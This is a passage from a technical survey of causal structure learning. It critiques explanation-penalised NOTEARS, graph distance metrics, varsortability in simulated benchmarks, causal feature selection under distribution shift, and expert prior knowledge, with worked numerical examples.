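Zečević and colleagues point out that their algorithm works whether or not the hypothesis is true, since it needs only a causal model from some source. The hypothesis matters for the feedback loop because it is the reason to treat a doctor's words as evidence about a graph.

### A distance between causal models

To compare two models, M₁ and M₂, over the same variables, Zečević and colleagues define this distance:

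d(M₁, M₂) = Σ |M₁(i, j) − M₂(i, j)| + q(P₁, P₂), summed over all pairs i ≠ j

Here M(i, j) is the effect of variable i on variable j, as in a causal effect matrix, and P is the distribution of the noise. The last term, q, is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. q is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1 when the divergence is measured in bits.

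In the two-variable example, a model in which X affects Y by 0.8 and a model in which X affects Y by −0.8 are 1.6 apart if the noise is the same. The distance between the first model and its reverse is also 1.6 (0.8 for the arrow removed and 0.8 for the arrow added), plus a noise term. A few observations would show which sign is wrong, but no number of them would show which way the arrow points. Two people's models can therefore be far apart even when data could not settle their disagreement.

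The 2021 version presents the distance for structural causal models in general. It also claims a one-to-one mapping between causal models and causal effect matrices, although it correctly notes elsewhere that the matrix contains less information than the model. The claim is wrong because many models share one matrix, so nobody can recover the model from the matrix. For example, if we change the spread of the noise in the health equation from 30 points to 3, every entry of the matrix stays the same, but the model now predicts that people of the same age and diet have nearly equal health.

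The noise term in the distance would separate those two models, but it can't separate models that differ only in the shape of a function. In the *χSPN* equations, age lowers health by age²/100, which the matrix summarises as −1 per year. Health therefore falls by 5 points between ages 20 and 30, and by 17 between 80 and 90. A model in which health falls by exactly 1 point every year would predict a loss of 10 in both cases. If the noise and the remaining equations are the same, the distance between the two models is zero, even though their predictions differ for most patients. A proper distance is zero only between identical things, so the 2021 claim fails for non-linear models. The 2022 version restricts the claim to linear models, where the coefficients do determine the functions, and so excludes the original health example.

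Even for linear models, the distance is hard to apply to people because it requires exact effects and noise distributions, which an explanation doesn't specify. The distance also depends on the units of measurement, as does the meaning of the word "mostly".

The distance also contributes little to the argument about truth. Zečević and colleagues conclude from the hypothesis and the distance that the existence of a "true" model is justified, but one can define distances between the models in any set, even if all of them are wrong. A true model may well exist, since something produced the patient records, but the distance is no reason to think so, or to expect the truth to lie where people's models are closest together.

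### When agreement is evidence

Agreement can be strong evidence when people's errors are independent and each person is more likely to be right than wrong. If eleven such people each have a 70% chance of getting the direction of an arrow right, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. But if a common misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time, and adding more people will make the majority less reliable. If all eleven learned the direction from the same textbook, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one person's opinion.

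Observational equivalence is another reason for caution, because neither people nor the learner can tell whether X causes Y or Y causes X just from watching them vary together. If people agree on a direction, they must have got it from something else. They may have changed X themselves and seen Y respond, or noticed that X always comes first, which are good reasons for a learner to trust them. They may instead share a habit of treating the more striking variable as the cause. Counting how many people agree does not distinguish these cases, so anyone who collects explanations should also ask how people know.

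Zečević and colleagues surveyed 22 people about the kidney stone example, describing stone size more generally as the patient's "pre-condition", and none drew the arrow from it to treatment. A learner that adopted this view would treat stone size as unrelated to the choice of treatment, so it would not compare patients with stones of the same size. It would rely on the misleading overall recovery rates and recommend the worse treatment.

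## How to test whether a learner has found the true structure

When researchers know the true causal graph, they can compare it directly with the learned graph. A learned model can get excellent scores on the two standard measures for this comparison and still produce absurd explanations. When the true graph is unknown, researchers often check instead whether a predictor stays accurate after a distribution shift, which is weaker evidence about structure.

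### Wrong arrows and wrong interventions

The structural Hamming distance counts the pairs of variables on which two graphs disagree. A missing, extra or reversed arrow adds 1. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) argues that this count doesn't reflect how well a graph predicts interventions, and proposes a second score.

Their structural intervention distance goes through every ordered pair of variables, i and j, and checks whether the learned graph gives a correct formula for how setting i affects j. The formula is the adjustment used earlier for food habits and health, with i's direct causes in place of age. If j is a direct cause of i in the learned graph, the formula predicts no effect. A pair counts as an error if the formula is wrong for at least some data the true graph could generate. The health example has four variables,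 which form 12 ordered pairs, so the distance can range from 0 to 12.

When Zečević and colleagues ran NOTEARS on that example, the learned graph had an extra arrow from age to mobility, and the effect of food habits on health was negative instead of positive. The extra arrow makes the structural Hamming distance 1, but the structural intervention distance is 0. Only mobility has different direct causes in the two graphs, so only the formulas for the effects of setting mobility change, and they still correctly predict no effect on the other three variables. Peters and Bühlmann proved that the structural intervention distance is 0 exactly when the learned graph contains every true arrow, even if it also contains extra ones.

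Other mistakes about the same four variables give very different scores:

| Learned graph | Structural Hamming distance | Structural intervention distance |
|---|---|---|
| Extra arrow from age to mobility | 1 | 0 |
| Extra arrows from age and food habits to mobility | 2 | 0 |
| No arrow from age to health | 1 | 1 |
| Arrow between age and food habits reversed | 1 | 6 |
| No arrows at all | 4 | 8 |

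Peters and Bühlmann showed that one wrong arrow among p variables causes at most 2(p − 1) wrong predictions about interventions, and the reversed arrow reaches that maximum. The direction of this arrow also determined whether the diet programme would help or harm.

Each score has a weakness that a learner could exploit. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) notes that when the true graph has few arrows, an empty graph can have a better structural Hamming distance than a denser one that includes many of the true arrows. The structural intervention distance has the opposite bias. It gives a perfect score to the graph in the second row of the table, which has every arrow that the causal order allows. With limited data, the unnecessary arrows would make the effects harder to estimate, but the score assumes exact estimation.

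Some learners return a set of graphs that fit the data equally well. Peters and Bühlmann suggest reporting the lowest and highest distance in the set. In the health example, eight graphs are consistent with the independences, and their distances range from 0 to 12. The set includes the true graph, but also a graph that gets every intervention wrong, in which mobility affects health and health affects food habits and age. A learner can therefore use all the information in the independences and still be unable to predict any intervention with confidence.

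### Why a good score can come with an absurd explanation

Both scores compare arrows and ignore the sign and size of effects, so neither detects the wrong sign behind the explanation that Hans's health is bad mostly because he eats well.

The structural intervention distance assumes that someone will use the learned graph to estimate the effects again from the data. That would work in the health example, because the graph correctly shows age as a common cause. But a structural causal explanation uses the coefficient the learner has already fitted, which here has the wrong sign. Zečević and colleagues attribute the wrong sign to the curved relationship between age and health, which NOTEARS approximates with a straight line. This is unlikely to be the whole reason if their data followed the *χSPN* equations, because with enough such data, the best linear fit of health to age and food habits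 still gives food habits an effect of +½.

*A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs* (2023) presents a version of that distance that uses the data as well as the graphs, but it would also miss the error in sign. Its algorithm returns 0 for a pair of variables when both graphs have a directed path from one to the other and the direct causes in one graph are a valid set to adjust for in the other. The distance between causal models that Zečević and colleagues defined does increase, by 1, when the effect of food habits changes from ½ to −½, but calculating it requires knowing the true effects.

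An experiment can reveal the error even when the true graph is unknown. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* describes interventional metrics, which measure how well a model predicts data from an intervention that the learner has not seen. For the diet programme, a model with an effect of −½ predicts that average health will fall by 25 points, but it rises by 25. However, such a test covers only the interventions that somebody has carried out.

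### How sorting by variance can imitate discovery

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that the simulations commonly used to test graph learners accidentally reveal the causal order. Each variable gets variance from its causes and adds its own noise, so variance tends to increase from cause to effect.

Suppose A has variance 1 and B := A + N, where N is independent noise with variance 1. B then has variance 2. NOTEARS looks for the acyclic graph with the smallest total squared error. For the graph A → B, that total is the variance of A, which nothing predicts, plus the variance left in B once A is known. The result depends on the units:

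| Scale of the data | Error for A → B | Error for B → A | Graph with the smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As simulated | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | A → B |
| A multiplied by 10 | 100 + 1 = 101 | 2 + 50 = 52 | B → A |
| Both rescaled to variance 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | tie |

With two variables, a learner that minimizes squared error always draws the arrow from the variable with lower variance to the one with higher variance. It therefore gets the direction right only if the scale of the data happens to match the causal order. Recording one variable in millimetres instead of centimetres can reverse the arrow.

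Reisach and colleagues measure how well the order of variables by variance agrees with their causal order. Their measure, "varsortability", is the fraction of directed paths in the true graph that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. At 1, sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order, and at 0.5 the variances carry no useful information about it. A typical linear simulation draws the size of each effect uniformly between 0.5 and 2, with either sign, and the standard deviation of each noise term from the same range. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in these simulations and above 0.71 in common non-linear ones.

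To find out how much of a learner's success this could explain, they built a deliberately naive method called sortnregress. It sorts the variables by variance, regresses each one on those before it, and drops the weak links. On simulated graphs with 50 variables and 1,000 observations, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, a similar learner, on both distances. They then rescaled every variable to variance 1. With no differences in variance left to sort by, sortnregress did no better than a random ordering. NOTEARS did far worse than before, and neither it nor GOLEM still recovered the true graph, or even the set of graphs with the same independences. Kaiser and Sipos independently reported the same drop for NOTEARS in 2021.

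Sorting variables by variance also worked in non-linear simulations. Reisach and colleagues drew an arrow from each variable to every variable with higher variance. For one type of sparse graph, this gave an average structural intervention distance of 7.7, compared with 27.9 for a random order.

Rescaling the data doesn't remove every clue to causal direction. In a chain X → Y → Z in which all effects and noise variances are 1, the variances are 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is 0.71 between X and Y and 0.82 between Y and Z, because noise makes up a smaller share of each later variable, and rescaling leaves correlations unchanged. Reisach and colleagues guessed the direction of simulated chains by assuming that correlations grow from cause to effect. On rescaled data, they were right 73% of the time for chains of three variables and 97% for chains of ten. The method works even for Gaussian chains,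 which generally can't be distinguished from their reverse using data alone, because the simulation draws all effects and noise levels independently from the same ranges. There is no reason to expect this pattern in nature. When effects were between 0.1 and 0.9 in size, accuracy was only about 56% for both lengths.

The health example does not have this flaw. In the *χSPN* equations, the variances are about 308 for food habits, 462 for mobility, 833 for age and 1,449 for health. Four of the eight directed paths lead to a higher variance, so varsortability is 0.5. The training experiment by Zečević and colleagues is more likely to have the flaw, because they generated random linear models following the original NOTEARS paper, whose simulations belong to the family that Reisach and colleagues criticised. The learner could use the variance pattern with or without the explanation penalty, so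 the pattern alone cannot explain a difference between the two. But it makes the results a poor guide to how the method would perform on patient records, where the units are arbitrary.

Reisach and colleagues recommend that anyone who simulates data report its varsortability and include sortnregress as a baseline. If a learner does no better than that baseline, its score is not evidence that it can discover causes. Their experiments don't establish how far the problem extends to learners they did not test, and their explanation of how NOTEARS exploits varsortability during training is partly conjecture.

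### Graph learners on real data

Reisach and colleagues also tested the learners on a standard dataset of signalling proteins in cells, with 853 observations of 11 proteins and an accepted graph of 17 arrows. Varsortability was 0.57, close to chance. Most algorithms did about as well as a random ordering or an empty graph, and the empty graph beat most of them on structural Hamming distance. Rescaling had small and inconsistent effects. This is one small dataset, but we would expect this result if the high scores in simulations came largely from the variances.

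Most real datasets have no accepted causal graph, so researchers have to use expert judgment about individual features. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used published research and medical advice to label the features in 16 datasets about health, work, education, social benefits and politics. They then ran three causal discovery algorithms to find the direct causes of each target. PC, which relies on independences, found any causes in only 4 of the 14 datasets with reported results. FCI, which allows for hidden confounders, did so in 1 of 14. Invariant causal prediction, which looks for features whose relationship to the target is the same across domains, did so in 1 of 6. PC identified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, but Nastl and Hardt consider it an effect.

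*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) reuses these labels on six datasets to test a learner designed to prefer causal features. At a model size of ten, the learner picked more causal features than its ordinary version on four datasets and tied on one. It also beat random selection on four datasets, while the ordinary version did so on two. These gains are modest, and other researchers dispute the labels used to measure them.

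### What accuracy after a shift can reveal

Testing a predictor in a new setting is an attractive substitute for checking its causal structure directly, because it requires neither a causal graph nor an experiment. The theoretical case for this test assumes that the data include all direct causes of the target, that the process producing the target from them stays the same, and that the shift between settings consists of interventions on the features. Under these assumptions, a predictor that uses the direct causes correctly has the smallest possible worst-case error, however large the interventions are. This guarantee covers only the worst case, so another predictor may be much more accurate under milder shifts.

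In the health example, the best prediction of health from its causes, age and food habits, has a typical error of 30 points, which is the spread of the noise. Adding mobility, which is an effect of health, reduces the error to about 17 points. This advantage remains in a region where people are older or eat differently, because neither change alters how health affects mobility. If people receive mobility scooters that add 40 points to everyone's mobility, the predictor that uses mobility will overestimate their health by about 55 points. But if the scooters add fewer than 18 points, it will still be more accurate than the causal predictor. The predictor that relies on an effect would therefore do better in tests under most of these shifts.

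Nastl and Hardt compared such predictors on their 16 tasks. Each dataset has natural domains, such as racial groups in the diabetes data, so they could train a model in some domains and test it in others. They called a feature "causal" only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects the feature. For diabetes, the causal features were education, sex, marital status and former smoking. A broader "arguably causal" group added features such as obesity and diet, which may affect diabetes but can also change after a diagnosis. They also labelled some features, such as high blood pressure, as effects of the target.

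Models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in both old and new domains on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features did at least as well as those that used only the causal ones. Using only the causal features also didn't protect against the drop in accuracy between domains. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the drop was significantly smaller for models with all the features. It was smaller for models with only the causal features just in the hospital mortality task, where they predicted the more common outcome for everyone. In all five tasks with features labelled as effects, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. Training methods designed to find causal or invariant features didn't change these results.

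Some of the causal labels may be wrong, so Nastl and Hardt also removed causal features one at a time and tried 500 random sets of features per task. Smaller sets beat the full set only on a task about whether a student answers a question correctly, and all of those sets lacked the feature that records which skill the question tests. The skill clearly affects the answer, so a causal predictor would include that feature, and these exceptions don't support causal predictors either.

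A more serious concern is that the causal sets were very small. The set for hospital mortality contained 5 of 7,491 features, and in seven tasks the resulting models did little more than predict the majority outcome. A model with so few features can be inaccurate even if all of them are true causes. The comparison therefore shows that discarding non-causal features was a bad strategy for these datasets, but not that causal relationships are unstable.

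### Replies and follow-ups

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the datasets where the causal predictors did worst. Many of the features labelled causal, including birthplace and race in the income data, were among those whose relationship to the target changed most between domains. For many non-causal features, that relationship hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels are wrong or there are unmeasured confounders, and they fault Nastl and Hardt for not checking stability before choosing the features. The two groups agree on the central point, since Nastl and Hardt had written that their results do not contradict the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data. But a stability check would select features for being stable, whether or not they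 are causes.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case in which the causal predictor wins. The target is y = ax + s(b · r) + noise, where x is the causal feature and r stands for the non-causal ones. In training s is 1, and in the test it is either 1 or −1. With a single feature in r, and with all weights and variances equal to 1, the mean squared errors would be:

| Predictor | s stays at 1 | s changes to −1 |
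|---|---|---|
| Uses only x | 2 | 2 |
| Uses x and r | 1 | 5 |

The simulation proves less about causes than it appears to. If we read the formula as a structural equation, r is a cause of y whose effect reverses. The example shows that a predictor should avoid features with unstable effects, which would be equally true if x were the non-causal feature.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues propose a more specific explanation in *When Shifts Happen* (2026): a hidden confounder is distributed differently in each domain. Suppose income affects both diet and health but isn't recorded. A predictor based on diet will then overestimate people's health in a poorer region. Postcode doesn't cause health, but it carries information about income. Including it can therefore partly make up for the missing cause and make the relationship between the features and health more stable across regions.

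Their experiments support the general pattern, but not the advice to use every feature. For boosted decision trees, accuracy in new domains was 69.9% with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal features added, and 77.0% with all features. For a simple neural network, the figures were 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3%. Adding the arguably causal features helped all five methods, but adding the rest helped only two and slightly hurt the other three.

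Good accuracy after a shift is weak evidence that a learner has found the causal structure. The predictor may rely on an effect or a proxy whose link to the target happened not to change in that shift. Even if the predictor uses exactly the right causes, its accuracy is little evidence about the rest of the graph. For example, the best prediction of health from age and food habits is the same whichever way the arrow between those two points. Accuracy also doesn't show which steps a network goes through to reach its output, but interchange interventions can test this.

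Poor accuracy does not refute a causal model. An important cause may be missing from the data or measured too noisily to be useful. The causal relationship may also differ between places. Nastl and Hardt cite research on class sizes, in which smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. A model trained in Tennessee could be right about the effect there and still make bad predictions for California.

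## Penalising a causal-graph learner for wrong explanations

Zečević and colleagues tested whether explanations help a learner find the right causal arrows. They added a penalty for wrong explanations to NOTEARS, the graph learner that got the effect of Hans's diet backwards.

### How NOTEARS searches for a graph

Trying every graph is hopeless beyond a few variables, since ten variables already allow more than four billion billion graphs without cycles. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, replaced the search through separate graphs with a smooth optimisation problem, in which a program adjusts all the arrows at once in small steps. NOTEARS represents a graph on d variables as a table W, where wᵢⱼ is the effect of variable i on variable j and zero means no arrow. It minimises

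F(W) = (1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² + λ Σ |wᵢⱼ|

subject to

h(W) = trace(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0

X is the data table, with n rows, and XW contains the prediction of each variable from its causes. The first term of F is therefore half the average squared error per row. The second term, the sparsity term, adds λ times the size of every effect, so arrows that hardly improve the predictions shrink to zero.

Without the condition on h, the program would use every variable to predict every other, which creates cycles. W∘W squares each entry of W, so positive and negative effects can't cancel. The diagonal of the k-th power of this table gives the total weight of all routes that leave each variable and return to it in k steps, and the exponential adds these up for every k. An acyclic graph has no such routes, so the trace (the sum of the diagonal) is exactly d and h is zero. For two variables with an effect a in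 one direction and b in the other, h = 2cosh(ab) − 2, so the program can remove the cycle gradually by shrinking either effect. The value of h is about 1.09 when both effects are 1, about 0.01 when one of them has fallen to 0.1, and 0 when either is gone.

In practice, NOTEARS adds terms in h to the loss and increases their weights in rounds, usually fewer than ten, until h is almost zero. It then deletes all effects below a fixed threshold. The loss has many local minima, and the program may stop at one that is not the lowest. Zheng and colleagues checked this on graphs with ten variables, which are small enough for another program to find the lowest value exactly. For one type of graph, with 20 observations and no sparsity term, the lowest possible loss was 3.85. NOTEARS reached 3.88 before deleting weak effects, and the true model scored 5.11. With 1,000 observations, all three values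 were close to 5. So when data are scarce, a better optimiser would not help, because a wrong model has a lower loss than the true one. Outside knowledge could help by changing the loss.

### Turning a disagreement into a penalty

With the explanation penalty, the quantity to minimise becomes

F(W) + μ Σ_q ‖E(W, q) − E*(q)‖²

Here q runs over the questions, E(W, q) is the explanation from the current graph, E*(q) is the supplied explanation, and μ is the penalty weight. Each explanation is a set of triples that record "because", "although" and "mostly" for each arrow. For the causes of Hans's bad health, the doctor's model gives (1, 0, 1) for age and (0, 1, 0) for food habits. The graph that NOTEARS learned gives (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1), since it makes his good diet the main reason. The squared difference is 1 for age and 3 for food habits, or 4 in total.

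The optimiser follows slopes, so it can't use this penalty directly. The penalty changes only when an effect changes sign, an arrow appears or disappears, or a different cause becomes the largest, and its slope is zero everywhere else. For example, if the learned effect of food habits is −0.5, moving it to −0.49 still leaves a good diet as a reason for bad health. The penalty stays at 4, and its slope doesn't indicate that the effect should rise.

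Zečević and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to imitate the rules. It learns from example explanations to produce roughly the right triples, and its output varies smoothly with W. The optimiser can then work backwards through the network to calculate which effects to change. One weakness is that the examples came from acyclic graphs, but W usually still contains cycles midway through the search, so the network has to extrapolate for much of the graph learner's training.

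*Robust Causal Discovery under Imperfect Structural Constraints* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) handles a similar jump, between an arrow existing and not existing, without training a second network. It replaces the jump with a sigmoid, a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the effect passes a threshold. The sign of an effect can be handled just as simply. The doctor's explanation implies that food habits improve health, so one could add max(0, −w)² to the loss, where w is the learned effect of food habits. This penalty is 0.25 when w is −0.5 and zero when w is positive, and its slope pushes a negative w up towards zero during training.

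The training algorithm printed in the 2021 version of the paper computes the explanation loss, but its update step uses only the loss from the data, so a learner that followed it literally would ignore the explanations. In the appendix, Zečević and colleagues describe adding the penalty to the NOTEARS loss, which suggests that the error is in the printed algorithm and not in the experiment.

### Ten data points per graph

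They generated 70 random linear models and used NOTEARS to infer 70 more graphs. For each of the 140 graphs, they computed answers to 50 random why questions, giving 7,000 explanations. Including inferred graphs makes sense because the imitator has to explain wrong graphs while the learner is still improving them. They then ran NOTEARS with and without the penalty on only ten data points per graph, supplying between 1 and 50 explanations.

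With the penalty, the learner drew fewer false arrows and found some true ones it had otherwise missed. In the graph that improved most, several false arrows into one variable disappeared and a missing arrow between two others appeared. Zečević and colleagues see this as initial evidence that explanations reduce the amount of data a learner needs, but say more experiments would be needed to claim a significant improvement.

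They plot the distribution of errors with and without the penalty, but they don't give an average improvement, a significance test or the number of graphs that got worse. The one graph they show in detail is the best case. With ten data points per graph, results vary a lot from run to run, so at least one graph would probably improve noticeably by luck.

They also did not compare the penalty with a simpler one. Increasing λ, the penalty on all effects, also removes false arrows, and Zheng and colleagues found that this sparsity term helped considerably with 20 observations. One could test whether the content of the explanations matters by supplying the same number of explanations from unrelated graphs. If false arrows still became rarer, the benefit would come from having an extra penalty and not from causal knowledge. It would also be useful to compare the penalty with translating each explanation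 into arrows and signs and imposing those directly.

Zečević and colleagues also don't report setting aside any graphs for the test, so the imitator may already have seen explanations from the test graphs. All the explanations came from models, not people. They were complete, used the same rules as the learner and contained no mistakes about the graph. A doctor couldn't offer explanations that met all three conditions.

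### Does the penalty always help?

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a learner trained with the penalty ends up strictly closer to the true model than the same learner trained without it. This can't be true when the learner recovers the true model from data alone, because its distance from the truth is then already zero and no explanation can reduce it. This case doesn't rule out the weaker conjecture that the penalty never does harm.

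A learner penalised for contradicting an expert would do worse than a plain learner if the expert's explanations were wrong. In the Gaussian example, X and Y both have variance 1 and X affects Y with a coefficient of 0.8. The NOTEARS loss, leaving out the sparsity term, is ½ × (1 + 0.36) = 0.68 for either direction of the arrow, so the plain learner's choice depends on where it starts. Even a tiny penalty for contradicting the expert breaks the tie. The learner then chooses the expert's direction even when it is wrong, whereas without the expert it would have been right some of the time.

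Where the loss does favour one direction, the outcome depends on the weight of the penalty. In the simulated pair A → B, where B has twice the variance of A, the loss is 1 for the true arrow and 1.25 for the reversed one. This gap is due only to the variances. An expert who wrongly says that A is high because B is high adds a penalty to the true graph, and if that penalty exceeds 0.25, the learner reverses the arrow. More data don't help, because the loss is an average per observation and the gap stays at 0.25. Dividing the penalty by the number of observations would let the gap outweigh it given enough data, but would make no difference to the tie between X and Y.

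Even correct prior knowledge can make a learned graph less accurate. In *The impact of prior knowledge on causal structure learning*, Constantinou, Guo and Kitson (2021) gave four search algorithms true statements about simulated data. Giving one of them, TABU, the correct time order of a tenth of the variables increased its error, measured by structural Hamming distance, by 9% on average. Such algorithms improve a graph one arrow at a time, so a true constraint that rules out some steps can make the search stop at a worse graph. NOTEARS searches differently, but its loss also has many local minima, and the penalty changes their shape, so a correct penalty could also lead to a worse graph.

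### Stating the arrows directly

An expert can skip explanations and specify which arrows to include or exclude, or which variables come first in time. These are hard constraints if the learned graph must satisfy them. Soft constraints, such as the explanation penalty, only influence the search.

Fixing the direction of one arrow often determines the direction of others. When X and Z become independent once Y is known, three graphs fit the data. If an expert says that X causes Y, only X → Y → Z remains, because an arrow from Z to Y would give X → Y ← Z, which the data rule out. The opposite claim, that Y causes X, is less useful because it leaves two graphs.

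In the health example, eight graphs fit the independences in the patient records. Different statements narrow them down as follows:

| Statement | Graphs left | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Age affects health | 3 | where food habits come in the causal order |
| Nothing affects age | 2 | whether diet affects health or health affects diet |
| The full explanation about Hans | 2 | whether age affects diet or diet affects age |
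| Mobility affects health (false) | 2 | the direction between age and diet |

"Nothing affects age" is a statement about time that anyone could make, and it rules out as many graphs as the full explanation about Hans. The two rule out different sets of graphs, so together they identify the true one. In the last row, the expert wrongly states that mobility affects health. Combined with the independences, this implies two more wrong arrows, from health to age and from health to food habits.

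Constantinou and colleagues measured how much such statements help in larger graphs. They used six published networks with between 8 and 109 variables, generated between 100 and a million observations from each, and drew the constraints at random from the true graph. The table gives the average change in the F1 score, which combines the share of learned arrows that are true with the share of true arrows the learner found. The percentages at the top are percentages of the number of arrows in the true graph or, for time order, of the number of variables.

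| Knowledge supplied | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required arrows, with direction | +10% | +18% | +28% | +60% |
| Required links, without direction | +5% | +10% | +17% | +38% |
| Forbidden links | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time order | 0 | −1% | +5% | +11% |

Part of the gain from required arrows is automatic, since the learned graph contains them and they count as correct. In the more informative comparison, between the first two rows, leaving out the directions reduced the gain by between a third and a half, even though the algorithms could try to work them out from the data.

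Forbidden links look useless here mainly because so few were used. One of the networks, Alarm, has 46 arrows and 620 pairs of variables with no arrow between them, and the experiment forbade at most 23 of these. An expert could often rule out hundreds at once. Surprisingly, forbidden links and time order also helped more when data were plentiful. The algorithms draw more arrows when they have more data, so there are more false ones to prevent.

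Constantinou and colleagues also tried a soft constraint, in which the search starts from an expert's graph but can move away from it. When data were limited, starting from the complete true graph helped less than fixing half of its arrows, because the algorithms left the true graph for one with a better score. Required arrows made the learned graphs more accurate but slightly worsened their fit to the data. With little data, fit is an unreliable sign of accuracy, and a constraint that the data can easily override is much less useful.

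These figures are for an expert who never makes a mistake, which Constantinou and colleagues note exaggerates the benefit of knowledge. They also note that using simulated data understates the benefit, because learners do better on simulated data than on real data and so need less help.

### When the expert is wrong

People often make the fairly harmless mistake of saying that one thing causes another without distinguishing direct effects from indirect ones. A doctor may say that age reduces mobility, although in the health model age reduces it only through health. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging* tests this mistake with a simulated expert who cannot tell direct effects from indirect ones.

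As expected in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), such an expert lets in extra arrows but doesn't make the learner miss true ones. The structural intervention distance hardly changed, because the extra arrows agreed with the true causal order.

Reversed arrows do more damage, and a learner will adopt them if it gives the expert's claims a fixed, high weight. Wang and colleagues try to avoid this by first checking each claim against the data. Their method, RoaDs, predicts every variable from its claimed causes and discounts any cause that adds little to the prediction. It then looks for steps that improve both the fit to the data and the agreement with the remaining claims, so nobody has to choose a fixed weight between the two. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, learning with the checked claims leads to the true graph as the data grow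 without limit. One condition is that a falsely claimed cause is independent of its supposed effect once the true causes among the claims are known.

The false claim that mobility affects health breaks this condition. Suppose an expert lists age, food habits and mobility as causes of health. On data from the *χSPN* equations, a linear prediction of health gives mobility a coefficient of about 1.4 and reduces the coefficient of food habits from 0.5 to about 0.15. The check would support the false cause and cast doubt on a true one. It can detect when an expert names an irrelevant variable, but not when the expert mistakes an effect for a cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one can rarely verify their condition without already knowing much of the true graph. They also note that people add prior knowledge mainly when data are scarce, which is when the theory guarantees least.

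Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues (2025), in *From Guess2Graph*, point out that wrong constraints, whether hard or soft, can cause errors that no amount of data will correct. They use an expert's guesses only to order the statistical tests. They build on PC, an algorithm that begins with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link when a test finds the two independent, either outright or after accounting for some of their neighbours. Each false link that remains adds neighbours, which leads to more tests and more chances of deleting a true link by mistake, so it helps to start with the links the expert doubts. A bad guess puts the tests in a poor order, but the test results still determine which links are deleted.

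In simulations with 20 variables and 100 observations, accuracy rose steadily with the share of links that the expert judged correctly. A redesigned version of PC, which can act on the expert's guesses sooner, gained the most and became the best method once the expert was right about at least 70% of the links. On 100 observations of the protein data, its F1 score rose by more than 30 percentage points as the simulated expert improved, while the score of ordinary PC with guesses hardly changed. Experts who did worse than chance reduced the score by about 8%. The gains shrank as the number of observations grew, because all the methods approached the same answer.

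These scores measure only whether the learner found the right links, not whether it got their directions right. The method is safe because independence tests make every decision, but for the same reason the expert can't choose between graphs that imply the same independences, such as X → Y and Y → X. The tests could instead narrow the candidates to such a set and let the expert choose among them, but the data could not correct a bad choice.

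## Using a causal graph to choose what a predictor must ignore

Someone who can't draw a whole causal graph may still know how one misleading feature became linked to the label, and that can be enough to improve a predictor. For example, if they know why source tags appear on horse pictures, they can train the classifier to make its output independent of the tag. The output can be independent across all the data or among examples with the same label. A predictor often can't satisfy both conditions, and the causal graph determines which one to require. Nastl and Hardt's results cast doubt on using only causal features, but the methods here have the narrower aim of stopping a predictor from relying on something whose link to the label is likely to change.

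### Reading independences from a graph

Waterbirds is a benchmark whose makers pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of each kind appear on the matching background in training. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe such data with a causal graph. The bird's features determine the label, the label determines the background (because the makers chose it that way), and the bird and background together determine the picture:

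- bird's features → label → background
- bird's features → picture ← background

A network turns each picture into a representation, a set of internal numbers from which it computes its answer. Ideally, this representation would depend only on the bird's features. Nobody can observe those features separately, but the graph implies which independences they satisfy, and training can push the representation to satisfy the same ones.

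D-separation is the rule for finding these independences. We check every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Knowing the value of a variable in the middle of a path normally blocks that path. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point into, which blocks the path until we know its value or that of one of its effects. Two variables are independent, given the values we know, if every path between them is blocked.

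Here, the path through the picture is closed because it contains a collider. The path through the label is open, since seeing a duck makes a water background more likely, but it closes once we know the label. Among waterbirds, knowing the bird's shape doesn't help us predict the background. The bird's features are therefore independent of the background among pictures with the same label, but not across all pictures.

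Requiring the classifier's answer to be independent of the background across all pictures would be a mistake. Suppose half of the pictures show waterbirds. A perfect classifier that looks only at the bird would answer "waterbird" for 95% of the pictures with water and 5% of those with land. Penalizing that difference would push the classifier towards misclassifying more birds.

### Three ways to get the same correlation

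The opposite requirement can be right when the correlation has a different origin. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) consider a system that predicts from the text of a product review whether readers will vote it helpful. Its prediction should not depend on whether the review is positive. But the type of product may affect both how positive the review is and whether readers vote it helpful, for instance if people review books more favourably and book buyers also vote more readily.

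Suppose half of all reviews are about books and, independently, half are detailed. All book reviews are positive, all other reviews are negative, and readers find a review helpful if it is detailed or about a book. Detail is then equally common in positive and negative reviews, so the output of a predictor that uses only detail is independent of sentiment across all reviews. Among helpful reviews, however, all the negative ones are detailed but only half of the positive ones are. The same-label requirement that suits Waterbirds would therefore penalise the right predictor here. Helpfulness is a collider between detail and product type, and comparing only helpful reviews opens the path between them.

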